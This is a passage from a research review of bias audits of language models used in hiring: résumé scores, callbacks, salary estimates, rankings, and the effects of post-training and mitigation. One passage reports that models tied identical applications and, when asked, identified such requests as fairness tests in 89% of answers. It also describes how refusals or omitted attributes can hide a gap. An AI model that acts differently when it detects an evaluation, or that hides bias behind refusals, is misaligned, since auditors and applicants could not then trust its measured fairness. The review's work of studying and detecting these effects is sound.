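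Some models with almost no average gap still changed their answers often when the name changed. GPT-oss-120b approved about 3,100 profiles under a White name but rejected 1,382 of them under a Black name. It rejected another 1,421 under a White name but approved them under a Black name, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The audit did not compare pairs of same-race names as a control, so we cannot tell how many of these changes were ordinary instability.

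In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found smaller gaps in newer models. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B on hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for a yes or no, a score from 1 to 5, and a ranking of four applicants. None of the 36 preplanned comparisons by race and gender was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the difference between Black and White names was −0.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2).

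That interval is narrow enough to exclude an average gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's. But the figure pools five models, and the hiring test used only 12 original profiles, each shown under 40 names, so it covers far fewer jobs than the 6,006 postings in the earlier audit. The profiles came from *AgentFairBench* (2026), where four of 34 gaps were significant after correction. White men's names scored lowest in all four. The researchers said this direction was the finding they would most expect a replication to overturn.

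### Scores

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned experience, education, skills and names at random, so the groups were equally qualified on average. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men. Black applicants scored 0.07 points lower than White applicants, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level.

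The 0.07-point racial penalty averages two larger effects in opposite directions. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. A Black-sounding name therefore raised a woman's score by 0.16 points and lowered a man's by 0.30. An auditor who compared applicants only by race could have missed the penalty for Black men.

Differences this small matter when an employer uses a cutoff. If applicants needed a score of 80, about 35% would pass. A Black woman would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a similar White man, a White woman 1.4 points more likely, and a Black man 1.4 points less likely.

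Human employers rank the four groups differently. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) ranks the 76 first names from the large field experiment by Kline and colleagues. Employers contacted applicants with White women's names most often, followed by those with White men's, Black men's and Black women's names. GPT-3.5 ranked Black women first but, like the employers, ranked Black men below White men.

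The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their summary of the results, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all the models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than White men.

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 people who had applied to teach in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and titles and replacing the applicant's college with a similar one. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Claude, then rated each version from 1 to 5.

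The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, though the racial differences were smaller for Mistral's two models. The models might have favored these applicants because they were applying to teach in a diverse district, so the researchers replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The gaps in GPT-3.5's ratings persisted after this change, and also when the researchers reworded the prompt or left out the interviews.

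*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) found no gender or racial effect in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, but it did find effects in three Mistral models. These results conflict less with the others than they seem to, because the study used a type of regression that sets weak effects to exactly zero. It could easily have removed an effect as small as half a point on a 100-point scale.

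A comparison between two groups also misses any effect that both share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with copies that had no name. A Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. A Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either a male or a female name than with no name. These effects could matter if the model saw only some applicants' names.

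All these tests kept qualifications equal. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) instead compared real applicants, using about 10,000 candidate–job pairs with names and contact details removed. The study counted a score at or above the model's median as a selection. Across nine language models, the racial group with the lowest selection rate was selected 0.64 to 0.81 times as often as the group with the highest. For gender, the ratio was between 0.85 and 1.00. With GPT-4o, the selection rate was 76.6% for Asian, 68.5% for White and 65.9% for Black applicants.

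The models never saw a name, so these gaps must come from the rest of the résumé. They could reflect real differences in experience, proxy cues or both. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model had a racial ratio of 0.957 in the same test, so they had a commercial interest in the comparison. Their data also include which candidates reached an interview, an offer or a job. These outcomes could be used to compare true positive rates, but they depend on the employers' own decisions.

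### Comparisons between candidates

A model that scores women higher may still rank men first. *FAIRE* (2025), a benchmark for résumé evaluation, tested both scoring and ranking. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave women slightly higher scores, but when it ranked pairs of candidates, men's average rank was 1.37 and women's was 1.63, where 1 is best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured men much more strongly in ranking, with averages of 1.11 for men and 1.89 for women. It put the man first about nine times in ten, although An, Huang and colleagues found that it scored women higher. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in ranking, with averages of 1.25 for women and 1.75 for men.

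According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a larger test by Rozado of 22 models across 70 professions found that nearly all the models favored women.

Current models may give no useful answer when candidates differ only in name. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names from four racial groups and allowed ties. The models tied all four copies every time. They also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race. When the researchers later asked the models what such a request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias.

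Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also built rankings from applications of different quality, rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and position. Only 2% of the models' answers then described a test of bias. With 750 of these rankings for hiring, they could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 rank positions. By comparison, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions.

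Some earlier software used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It retrieved the résumés whose numbers were closest to those of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan tested three such models in 2024 and found that they favoured women's names in 11.1% of cases, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. Men's names were not necessarily favoured in the rest, since a comparison can also show no clear difference. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and retrieving résumés this way is a different task from asking a chatbot for a decision.

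### Salary estimates

The clearest recent evidence of an advantage for men comes from Keita and colleagues' own experiment. They took the same public collection of 2,484 résumés that Veldanda and colleagues used and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of gender (male or female) and racial or ethnic group (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American or White). They gave every version to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and one each from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. They tested each model in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training, for a total of ten combinations of model and role.

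In all ten, the average salary estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The work history, education and skills were identical, but the versions differed in wording as well as name. In one pair, the female version was "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager". The male version was "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead", a role for which a recruiter could reasonably pay more.

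To separate the two causes, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and made all four combinations of a male or female name line (name, title and pronouns) with male-coded or female-coded descriptors. Each effect is the difference in salary estimates between the male and female versions of one part when the other part stays the same. The two effects add up to the full gap. The table gives them as percentages of the average estimate for the original female versions. A positive number means a higher salary estimate for the male name line or the male-coded descriptors, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

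| Model | Recruiter: name line | Recruiter: descriptors | Senior expert: name line | Senior expert: descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | +1.03* | −0.19 | +1.49* |
| DeepSeek | +1.47* | +1.03* | +0.45 | +1.51* |
| Llama | +1.33* | +2.34* | +1.99* | +1.68* |
| Mistral | +1.19* | +2.48* | +0.47 | +2.85* |

The descriptors raised the estimate in all eight cases, and the male name line raised it in four. Where the name line had a significant effect, it accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. The headline result of ten out of ten therefore overstates the evidence for bias based on gender alone. In GPT-4o-mini, the descriptors could explain the whole gap.

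The descriptors still matter for fairness if men and women tend to describe themselves differently, or if other people describe them differently. But Keita and colleagues generated these phrases with a language model and did not check how strongly people associate them with either gender. The experiment shows that such wording can change a salary estimate, but not by how much on real résumés.

A salary estimate is also ambiguous, because a model may treat the question as a forecast of what the applicant would earn. An accurate forecast for an unequal labour market would include a gender gap, and an employer who used it to set pay would perpetuate that gap. Telling the models to base the estimate only on the name, while still giving them the whole résumé, widened the gender gap in their estimates in eight of the ten cases. Keita and colleagues treat this as a stress test, because the instruction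 may itself lead a model to rely on the name.

They also asked for ten suitable job titles and a short recommendation. The first title was managerial slightly more often for men than for women, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. The recommendations described women in warmer terms and men in more assertive ones, but mostly repeated the words the researchers had added. Racial differences in salary varied by model and are hard to interpret, because each group's résumés mentioned different affiliations and, for some groups, a language.

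### Why the audits disagree

The results for GPT-3.5 differ from one experiment to the next:

| Experiment | Task | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and colleagues | Match to a job category | No significant race or gender gap |
| Gao and colleagues | Callback | White names and men favoured |
| An, Huang and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Women favoured, Black men penalised |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women and minority applicants favoured |
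| Iso and colleagues | Match score from 1 to 10 | No clear race or gender gap |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Men favoured |
| An, Acquaye and colleagues | Hiring email | Hispanic women highest, Hispanic men lowest |

OpenAI released several versions under this name, which may explain some of the variation. Gaebler and colleagues found preferences for women and minority applicants in Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier, so the table rules out a simple switch from favouring White men in 2023 to favouring other groups in 2024. Gao and colleagues' evidence of bias towards White men comes from one model on one task. They gave the same profiles to 13 other models, and none favoured White names or men. A model's generation therefore probably matters, but it does not determine the direction of bias by itself.

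The task matters too, as the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku show. With DeepSeek's models, women had an advantage of 2.12 points in callbacks, while a male name line alone raised the recruiter's salary estimate by about 1.5%. The two experiments used different versions of the model and different résumés, so the comparison is only suggestive. GPT-4o-mini also favoured women in callbacks and men in salaries, but its salary gap came from the descriptors, so its responses to names do not conflict.

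The size of the gap can also depend on how qualified the applicants are. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), An, Acquaye and colleagues asked five models to write an email telling an applicant the outcome of an application. The prompts contained a first name and, in most cases, a job title and a phrase about qualifications, but did not specify the outcome. Mistral-7B accepted 98.5% of both White men and White women when they were described as "highly qualified", and fewer than 0.5% of each when they were described as "not qualified". When they were described as "somewhat qualified", it accepted 52.8% of White men and 42.9% of White women. A test that used only the other two descriptions would have missed this gap of about ten points.

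The same experiment shows why race and gender need to be tested together. GPT-3.5 wrote acceptance emails to 28.2% of Hispanic women and 24.5% of Hispanic men, the highest and lowest rates of the six groups. The average for Hispanic applicants is 26.3%, almost the same as the overall average of 26.1%, so a test of race alone would have missed this gap.

Researchers also signal race and gender in different ways. Gao and colleagues changed only the name, Gaebler and colleagues also changed pronouns and titles, and Keita and colleagues added affiliations and descriptors. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the type of signal matters. The study asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice and signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or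 an explicit label.

For each signal, they measured how far the answer to each question moved from the answer given without any signal. Different lists of Black names moved the answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99, but the correlation was only about 0.49 between Black dialect and the other signals that a user was Black. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others led to less favourable ones. The tasks did not involve hiring, but the results suggest that a finding about names may not apply to a résumé that reveals race in another way.

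Details in the prompt can also affect the gaps. An, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women more, and penalised Black men less, when applicants came from California or New York than when they came from Florida, Georgia or Texas. They suspect that the model responded to the states' politics, although five states are too few to establish this. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which realistic details about the company led to gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

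An apparent effect of wording can also come from a mistake in the study's design. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points under one version. They then found that their schedule had assigned weaker applications to the Black names. Those applications averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. On the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01 points. A paired résumé test prevents this error only if every subset of the data keeps the pairs intact.

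### Whether a reversed gap is unfair

Gao and colleagues argue that both the old bias and its reversal are unacceptable, because a screener that favours any group "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment". On this view, if a model rejects a White man because of his name, he has the same complaint as a Black woman it rejects because of hers, regardless of discrimination elsewhere in the labour market.

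The other view is that a preference for disadvantaged applicants could compensate for discrimination by people. Researchers have suggested this more often than they have argued for it. An, Huang and colleagues write that the scores they found have "the potential to mitigate the gender bias" in human hiring, while the penalty for Black men might remain. Iso and colleagues suggest that an early Llama model's preference for women in some jobs may have been an attempt to counterbalance bias in society, but warn that this could make hiring less fair.

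The models' preferences for Black applicants are mostly too small to offset much of recruiters' preference for White applicants. Suppose a model approves 49.5% of Black and 48.5% of White applicants, roughly as Qwen3.5-397B did. Recruiters then contact 23.0% of the approved Black applicants and 25.1% of the approved White applicants, the rates that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. Overall, 11.4% of Black and 12.2% of White applicants hear from the employer. If the model had approved both groups at the same rate, the figures would have been 11.3% and 12.3%. To equalize them, the model would have to favor Black applicants by about 4.3 percentage points, a larger preference than any model in Gao and colleagues' audit showed for Black names.

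A larger preference would still be poorly targeted, because a minority of the firms in the same field experiment accounted for much of the discrimination. A model with one fixed preference would compensate too little at those firms and too much at firms that do not discriminate. The case for a gender preference is weaker still, because employers contacted men and women equally often on average. A preference for women might help at companies that favour men, but it would add to the bias at companies that already favour women.

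## Sanitisation by developers and the attributes it covers

Sanitisation is any change a developer makes to a model to stop it from showing bias. A developer can filter the text the model learns from, train it on examples of fair answers, or add a separate program that blocks some of its answers. The definition includes changes that only hide a bias as well as those that remove it.

Veldanda and colleagues suggested sanitisation as a reason for their small race and gender gaps. Spelled out, the hypothesis has four premises:

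1. Developers had trained the 2023 models to avoid bias.
2. They had started with race and gender.
3. This training caused the models to treat applicants equally by race and gender.
4. The training left out pregnancy, parental leave and political affiliation, so biases on those attributes remained.

The 2023 results fit these premises, but a small gap can have other causes.

### Five outcomes that can look alike

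| Outcome | What an auditor may see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The bias is gone | No gap and few discordant pairs | Repeat the test with other signals of the attribute |
| The bias is reversed | A small gap, if the audit gives only its size | Report which group the model favours |
| The model refuses to answer | No gap among the answers it gives | Count refusals for each group |
| The model omits the attribute | A summary or explanation that does not mention it | Test the decision as well as the text |
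| The model passes direct tests only | No gap when the prompt states the attribute | Signal the attribute indirectly, for example by dialect |

The 2023 race gaps could conceal a slight reversal, because Veldanda and colleagues published them without signs.

Refusals can completely hide a racial gap in approvals. Suppose a model approves 90 of 100 résumés with White-sounding names. When the same résumés have Black-sounding names, it refuses to process 20 and approves 72 of the other 80. The approval rate among processed résumés is 90% for both groups, but 18 fewer résumés with Black-sounding names are approved. Bard's blocked summaries in 2023 could have hidden such a gap.

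A model that leaves an attribute out of its summaries may still treat applicants unfairly because of it. GPT-3.5's summaries usually left out pregnancy, but the pregnancy flag greatly changed its decisions on full résumés.

### What developers measure

Anthropic published a discrimination test in December 2023, two months after Veldanda and colleagues released their experiment. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as loans, visas and job offers. A yes was always the better outcome for the person concerned. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability p that Claude 2.0 would answer yes. They then compared the log odds,

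log(p / (1 − p))

with those for a 60-year-old White man. They called the difference the discrimination score. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%.

On average, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-White group, and it disadvantaged people over 60. Only two of the test's 70 questions concerned job offers, so these results describe decisions in general more than hiring. The test covered age as well as race and gender, but not pregnancy or politics. The researchers noted that others could easily extend it to more attributes.

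Anthropic's more recent tests cover more attributes but are less related to hiring. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). One BBQ question describes two book club organisers, aged 78 and 22, and asks who was forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown". A second version of the question adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some names, so the correct answer is the 22-year-old.

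Mythos 5.1 correctly answered "unknown" to 100% of the ambiguous questions. It correctly answered 89.9% of the questions that gave enough information, but was slightly more likely to withhold the correct answer if that answer would confirm a stereotype. Its bias score of −0.91%, where zero means no bias in either direction, shows a mild overcorrection.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) lists the nine attributes BBQ covers as age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. BBQ does not cover pregnancy, parental leave or political affiliation. Anthropic publishes one bias score for each type of question, not one for each attribute. Only 1,556 of the benchmark's 58,492 questions concern disability, so if every question has equal weight, even a large bias on disability would barely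 change the published scores.

A perfect score on the ambiguous questions is also weak evidence about hiring. It shows that a model will decline to guess when "unknown" is an option, but an employer who needs a shortlist doesn't offer that option. Some models that declined to choose between equally qualified applicants showed preferences when researchers made them choose.

Developers test for political bias separately. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that the company trains Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality. Anthropic's test now has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. Another Claude model grades the answers. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor. When Anthropic ran an earlier version of the test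 on several companies' models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI reported a 30% reduction in political bias for GPT-5 on its own test of 500 prompts, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

These tests measure how a model discusses political views, not how it treats people who hold them. A model could write equally good speeches for both parties and still reject more Republicans for teaching jobs, as GPT-3.5 did in 2023. An auditor would need a paired résumé test to detect this bias.

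According to the system card, post-training aims to make the model's behaviour match the values in Claude's constitution, a public document. The card does not list the attributes for which Anthropic trained the model to avoid bias, so readers can see some of what the company tests but not what it changed in training. For the 2023 models, it is plausible that developers had mitigated bias, but the evidence that they began with race and gender is indirect.

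### Which attributes the law singles out

Employment law gives companies a reason to address race and gender bias first. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain independent bias audits. The audits compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. An employer can meet this requirement without testing for bias based on pregnancy, disability, age or politics.

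The audit covers fewer attributes than anti-discrimination law does. Federal law has prohibited pregnancy discrimination since 1978, and some jurisdictions protect political affiliation, as Veldanda and colleagues note. A model that rejects pregnant women could therefore expose an employer to a lawsuit even if it passes the city's audit.

Lawsuits can cover attributes that audits leave out. The class action against Workday, for example, concerns age as well as race and sex. The June 2026 ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether the software had discriminated. Gao and colleagues describe the case as the first to broadly target algorithmic decisions in hiring. They also note that the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires continued monitoring and conformity assessments, which check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

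Developers have a different incentive to address political bias. Fortune reports that AI companies must now deal with the Trump administration's procurement rules, and that complaints of political bias can become a serious business risk. This may help explain why companies now publish tests for political bias, though those tests do not involve hiring.

Legal pressure is a weaker explanation for the 2023 results. Local Law 144 took effect after the main models in the experiment had become available, and it regulates employers, not model developers. Developers may have anticipated such laws, but they could also have focused on race and gender because researchers and journalists tested for those biases most often.

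### Models before and after post-training

If training removed a racial bias, the model should have had that bias beforehand. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested this on open models whose developers publish both the pre-trained and finished versions.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the two versions of ten models. For each of 76 occupations, they created ten tests, each with one vacancy and two applicants. They changed one applicant's name to signal race and gender, and the graduation date to signal an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model chose between the two applicants 20 times for every combination, with the order reversed half the time.

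On average, post-training raised callbacks for Black applicants relative to White applicants, and for women relative to men, by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The average change on race is close to zero without two models, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4, which both changed as the sanitisation hypothesis predicts. Before post-training, Gemma 3 called back Black applicants 7.1 points less often than White applicants; afterwards, the gap was 0.2 points. Granite 4 went from a 6.5-point gap against Black applicants to a 1.0-point gap in their favour.

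The age gap changed more, and in the other direction. Post-training lowered callbacks for older applicants by 3.6 points on average, and lowered them in eight of the ten models. All the finished models disadvantaged older applicants, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. Granite 4 had no age gap before post-training and a gap of 10.0 points afterwards.

Granite 4 therefore treated applicants almost equally by race but heavily penalised age, a contrast similar to the one Veldanda and colleagues found between race and pregnancy. But Veldanda and colleagues hypothesise that training leaves older biases untouched, and Granite 4's age penalty appeared only after training. Bone and colleagues also examined intermediate versions of Olmo 3, a model from the research institute AllenAI, and traced its increased age bias to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. That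 stage also improved the model's ability to select applicants by their qualifications more than any other stage did.

Some of the age penalty may reflect how quickly applicants seemed to have progressed rather than their age. The researchers changed the graduation date but not the applicant's other qualifications, so an older applicant could appear to have taken longer to achieve the same things. A human recruiter might draw the same conclusion, but it would still put older applicants at a disadvantage.

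The second comparison, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), covers 177 occupations and ten matched pairs of pre-trained and finished models. Each résumé contained a block of text stating the applicant's gender, race and disability status. The model then chose between two applicants with different qualifications.

Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black applicants by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large because the original effects were tiny. The table gives approximate effects calculated from the published changes. A figure of +10% means the model chose the group 10% more often than an otherwise identical comparison group.

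| Group | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +2.6% | +13.5% |
| Black applicants, compared with White applicants | +1.9% | +10.0% |
| Disabled applicants, compared with non-disabled applicants | −3.4% | −8.4% |

On average, the pre-trained models had no bias against women or Black applicants for sanitisation to remove, and if anything they slightly favoured both groups. This is evidence that models don't generally learn a preference for White applicants from pre-training text, although Gemma 3 and Granite 4 show that individual models can.

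Pre-trained models are also poor at this task. Their choices had almost no relation to the applicants' qualifications, and a model that chooses nearly at random cannot show much bias. Post-training multiplied the weight on each qualification by 3.4 to 4.5. The weight on disability grew only 2.5-fold, so the disability penalty shrank by a quarter to almost a half relative to qualifications. The weights on being female or Black grew about fivefold, slightly more than those on qualifications. Much of the "amplification" could therefore come from models learning to do the task at all, though applicants face the full penalty either way.

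The two comparisons agree more closely than they first appear to, because they report their results in different units. Wang and colleagues found shifts in log odds of 0.101 for women and 0.077 for Black applicants. In their statistical model, a change in log odds alters the chance of selection by at most a quarter of that change, so these shifts amount to at most 2.5 and 1.9 percentage points. That is not far from the shifts of 1.1 to 1.5 points that Bone and colleagues measured.

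*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looked for similar changes outside hiring by measuring the expertise and reading level of text that models wrote for different demographic groups and occupations. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, generally raised the expertise scores but left the groups in much the same order. Gemma-2-9B was an exception, as its finished version had lower expertise scores for White people.

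All of these experiments measure the effect of post-training as a whole. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions and answer questions, so a change in bias may not come from an attempt to reduce it. The models tested are also newer than the 2023 experiment. Researchers could still run the original résumé test before and after post-training on at least one model family from that experiment, Llama-2, because Meta published both versions.

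### What the training examples cover

AllenAI publishes all of Olmo 3's training data, which gives a rare look at what a developer included. Wang and colleagues searched the 110,295 safety examples in one of the model's post-training datasets, about 5% of the total. Gender appeared in 5.8% of these examples, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%.

The differences were larger among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that advocated equal standing for the group, disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

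The researchers then changed one applicant's stated gender, race or disability and measured how far this moved the model's internal calculations toward choosing that applicant. At the model's final layer, post-training had raised this effect for women (+0.267) and Black applicants (+0.440) and lowered it for disabled applicants (−0.083).

This is the most direct evidence that developers pay more attention to race and gender than to other attributes. But it covers only one developer and three attributes, and a fair number of the examples were about disability. The researchers did not add examples about disability and retrain the model, which would have tested whether the shortage caused the penalty. They also did not count examples about pregnancy or political affiliation.

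### A name compared with a sentence

The main objection to the 2023 comparison is that Veldanda and colleagues stated pregnancy explicitly ("Please note that I am currently pregnant") but left the model to infer race from a name such as "Lakisha". Larger gaps on pregnancy might therefore reflect a stronger signal rather than a difference in training.

Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 noticeably favoured every non-White group when a prompt stated a person's race. The effect was much smaller when the prompt gave only a name, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant. An auditor who used only names could have concluded that being Black had no effect on the model's decisions.

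Veldanda and colleagues also tested Claude-2, using names to signal race and gender, and found race gaps of 3.1 to 4.1 points and gender gaps of 2.3 to 5.8 points. None was statistically significant, but the test was too small to reliably detect gaps of this size. Stating race explicitly might have produced a larger gap, and Tamkin and colleagues' results suggest that gap would have favoured Black applicants. Sanitisation may therefore have reversed the bias, although the 2023 test appeared to show that the bias was gone.

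The objection does not fully explain the results of Wang and colleagues, who stated gender, race and disability in the same block of text, making the signals about equally explicit. Finished models still favoured women and Black applicants and, on average, penalised disabled applicants. Every résumé also stated whether the applicant had a disability, so the mere presence of an unusual sentence cannot explain the penalty.

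Bone and colleagues' experiment indicated race through names and age through graduation dates, without stating either explicitly. A date is probably easier to interpret than a name. The finished models had larger gaps on age than on race, which supports a real difference between attributes, but the differences are much smaller than Claude's gaps on pregnancy and politics in 2023. The explicit wording used for pregnancy and politics could explain much of the size of those gaps.

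A better test would state every attribute equally clearly. One version of a résumé might mention volunteering for a Black professional association, another for a parents' group and a third for a political party. Each would be compared with a version that mentions a neutral association. The auditor could then repeat the test with weaker signals of all three attributes.

### Models with small gaps on everything

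Bard and Llama-2-13b showed little bias on any attribute in the three main job categories, which is a problem for the simple form of the hypothesis. If developers had sanitised these models only for race and gender, both should have shown large gaps on the other attributes.

Google and Meta may have trained their models more broadly, or taught them a general rule about ignoring personal details. Veldanda and colleagues favoured a similar explanation for Bard. If this is right, mitigation can extend beyond the obvious attributes, and the hypothesis describes only some developers.

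Bard may also have been less affected by irrelevant information, since it was far more accurate than Claude. But GPT-3.5 was almost as accurate as Bard and still reacted strongly to the pregnancy flag. Llama-2-13b may simply have approved nearly everyone.

Across all 24 job categories, Bard had some significant gaps on the flags but none on race or gender. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is much weaker in Bard than in Claude. We would also expect the pattern if a sentence is a stronger signal than a name, so Bard's results cannot settle the question.

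### Bias that remains on race and gender

Even for race and gender, a model that passes a direct test may still be biased. Gonen and Goldberg argued this in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent words. Other researchers had tried to remove gender bias by making words such as "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias before this change and used a program to sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups still matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time with one method of removing bias and 85.6% with another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other stereotypically female words.

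Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found a similar problem with dialect in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024). They gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary criminal trials, the models convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English. Training on human feedback made models more positive about Black people when a prompt named the group, but it did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

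Most résumés use standard English, so that experiment's finding is more relevant to software that reads cover letters or conducts interviews. The experiment covered models up to GPT-4, but Tonneau and colleagues found that newer models still respond differently to dialect than to other signals of race, at least when they give advice.

In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted a psychological test for associations that people may not admit to. They had models match names or groups with words, or assign two people to two roles, rather than asking them whether a stereotype was true. Eight models trained to avoid bias still produced stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4, for example, tended to assign people with White-sounding names to supervisory jobs and people with other names to clerical ones.

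These tasks make a weak association easy to detect because the model must give each person a different role, whereas in ordinary screening it can approve both. The results are therefore compatible with audits that find almost no race gap in callbacks. They are most relevant when an employer asks a model which of several jobs suits an applicant.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that post-training reduced a model's agreement with openly racist statements. But in a word-matching test, the model linked "black" with negative words 91.4% of the time after post-training, up from 64.1% before. An unbiased model would do so half of the time. The researchers think the trained model treated "black" and "white" as colours when the context was ambiguous, so its training about race had no effect.

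When the same kind of test used racial names, the trained model's rate was only 38.5%. Post-training therefore seems to have worked when the model detected that the question concerned race. Names on résumés are closer to this test, so the 91.4% figure is a poor guide to résumé screening. It is more relevant to proxy cues that a model does not associate with race.

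## Whether reducing one bias worsens others

Reducing a model's race and gender bias could leave its other biases unchanged, make them harder to notice, or make them worse. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

A researcher has to measure a bias before and after mitigation to find out whether it stayed the same or grew. Veldanda and colleagues could not do this, so Claude's large gaps on pregnancy and political party could have stayed the same or grown. They did run a small before-and-after test with their employer statement, which closed most of the pregnancy gap but left the party gap unchanged. A bias can also become harder to notice without changing, for example when an employer stops testing because average results on race and gender are good.

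When models were compared before and after post-training, the penalties for age and disability were larger afterwards, but post-training changes far more than bias. Two newer experiments targeted one bias at a time and measured the effect on others. This effect is called spillover, whether it increases or decreases the other bias.

### Four techniques on ten models

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four bias mitigation techniques to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They aimed each technique at gender, race, religion and profession bias in turn, for a total of 160 interventions. They then tested every altered model for all four biases, so 160 of the 640 evaluations measured the targeted bias and 480 measured the others.

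The simplest technique was to add a prompt instruction to avoid stereotypes. Two others, logit steering and activation patching, subtracted a "bias direction" from the numbers the model computes as it processes text, either at one layer or at the last five. The fourth, BiasEdit, changed some of the model's parameters so that it would assign equal probability to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

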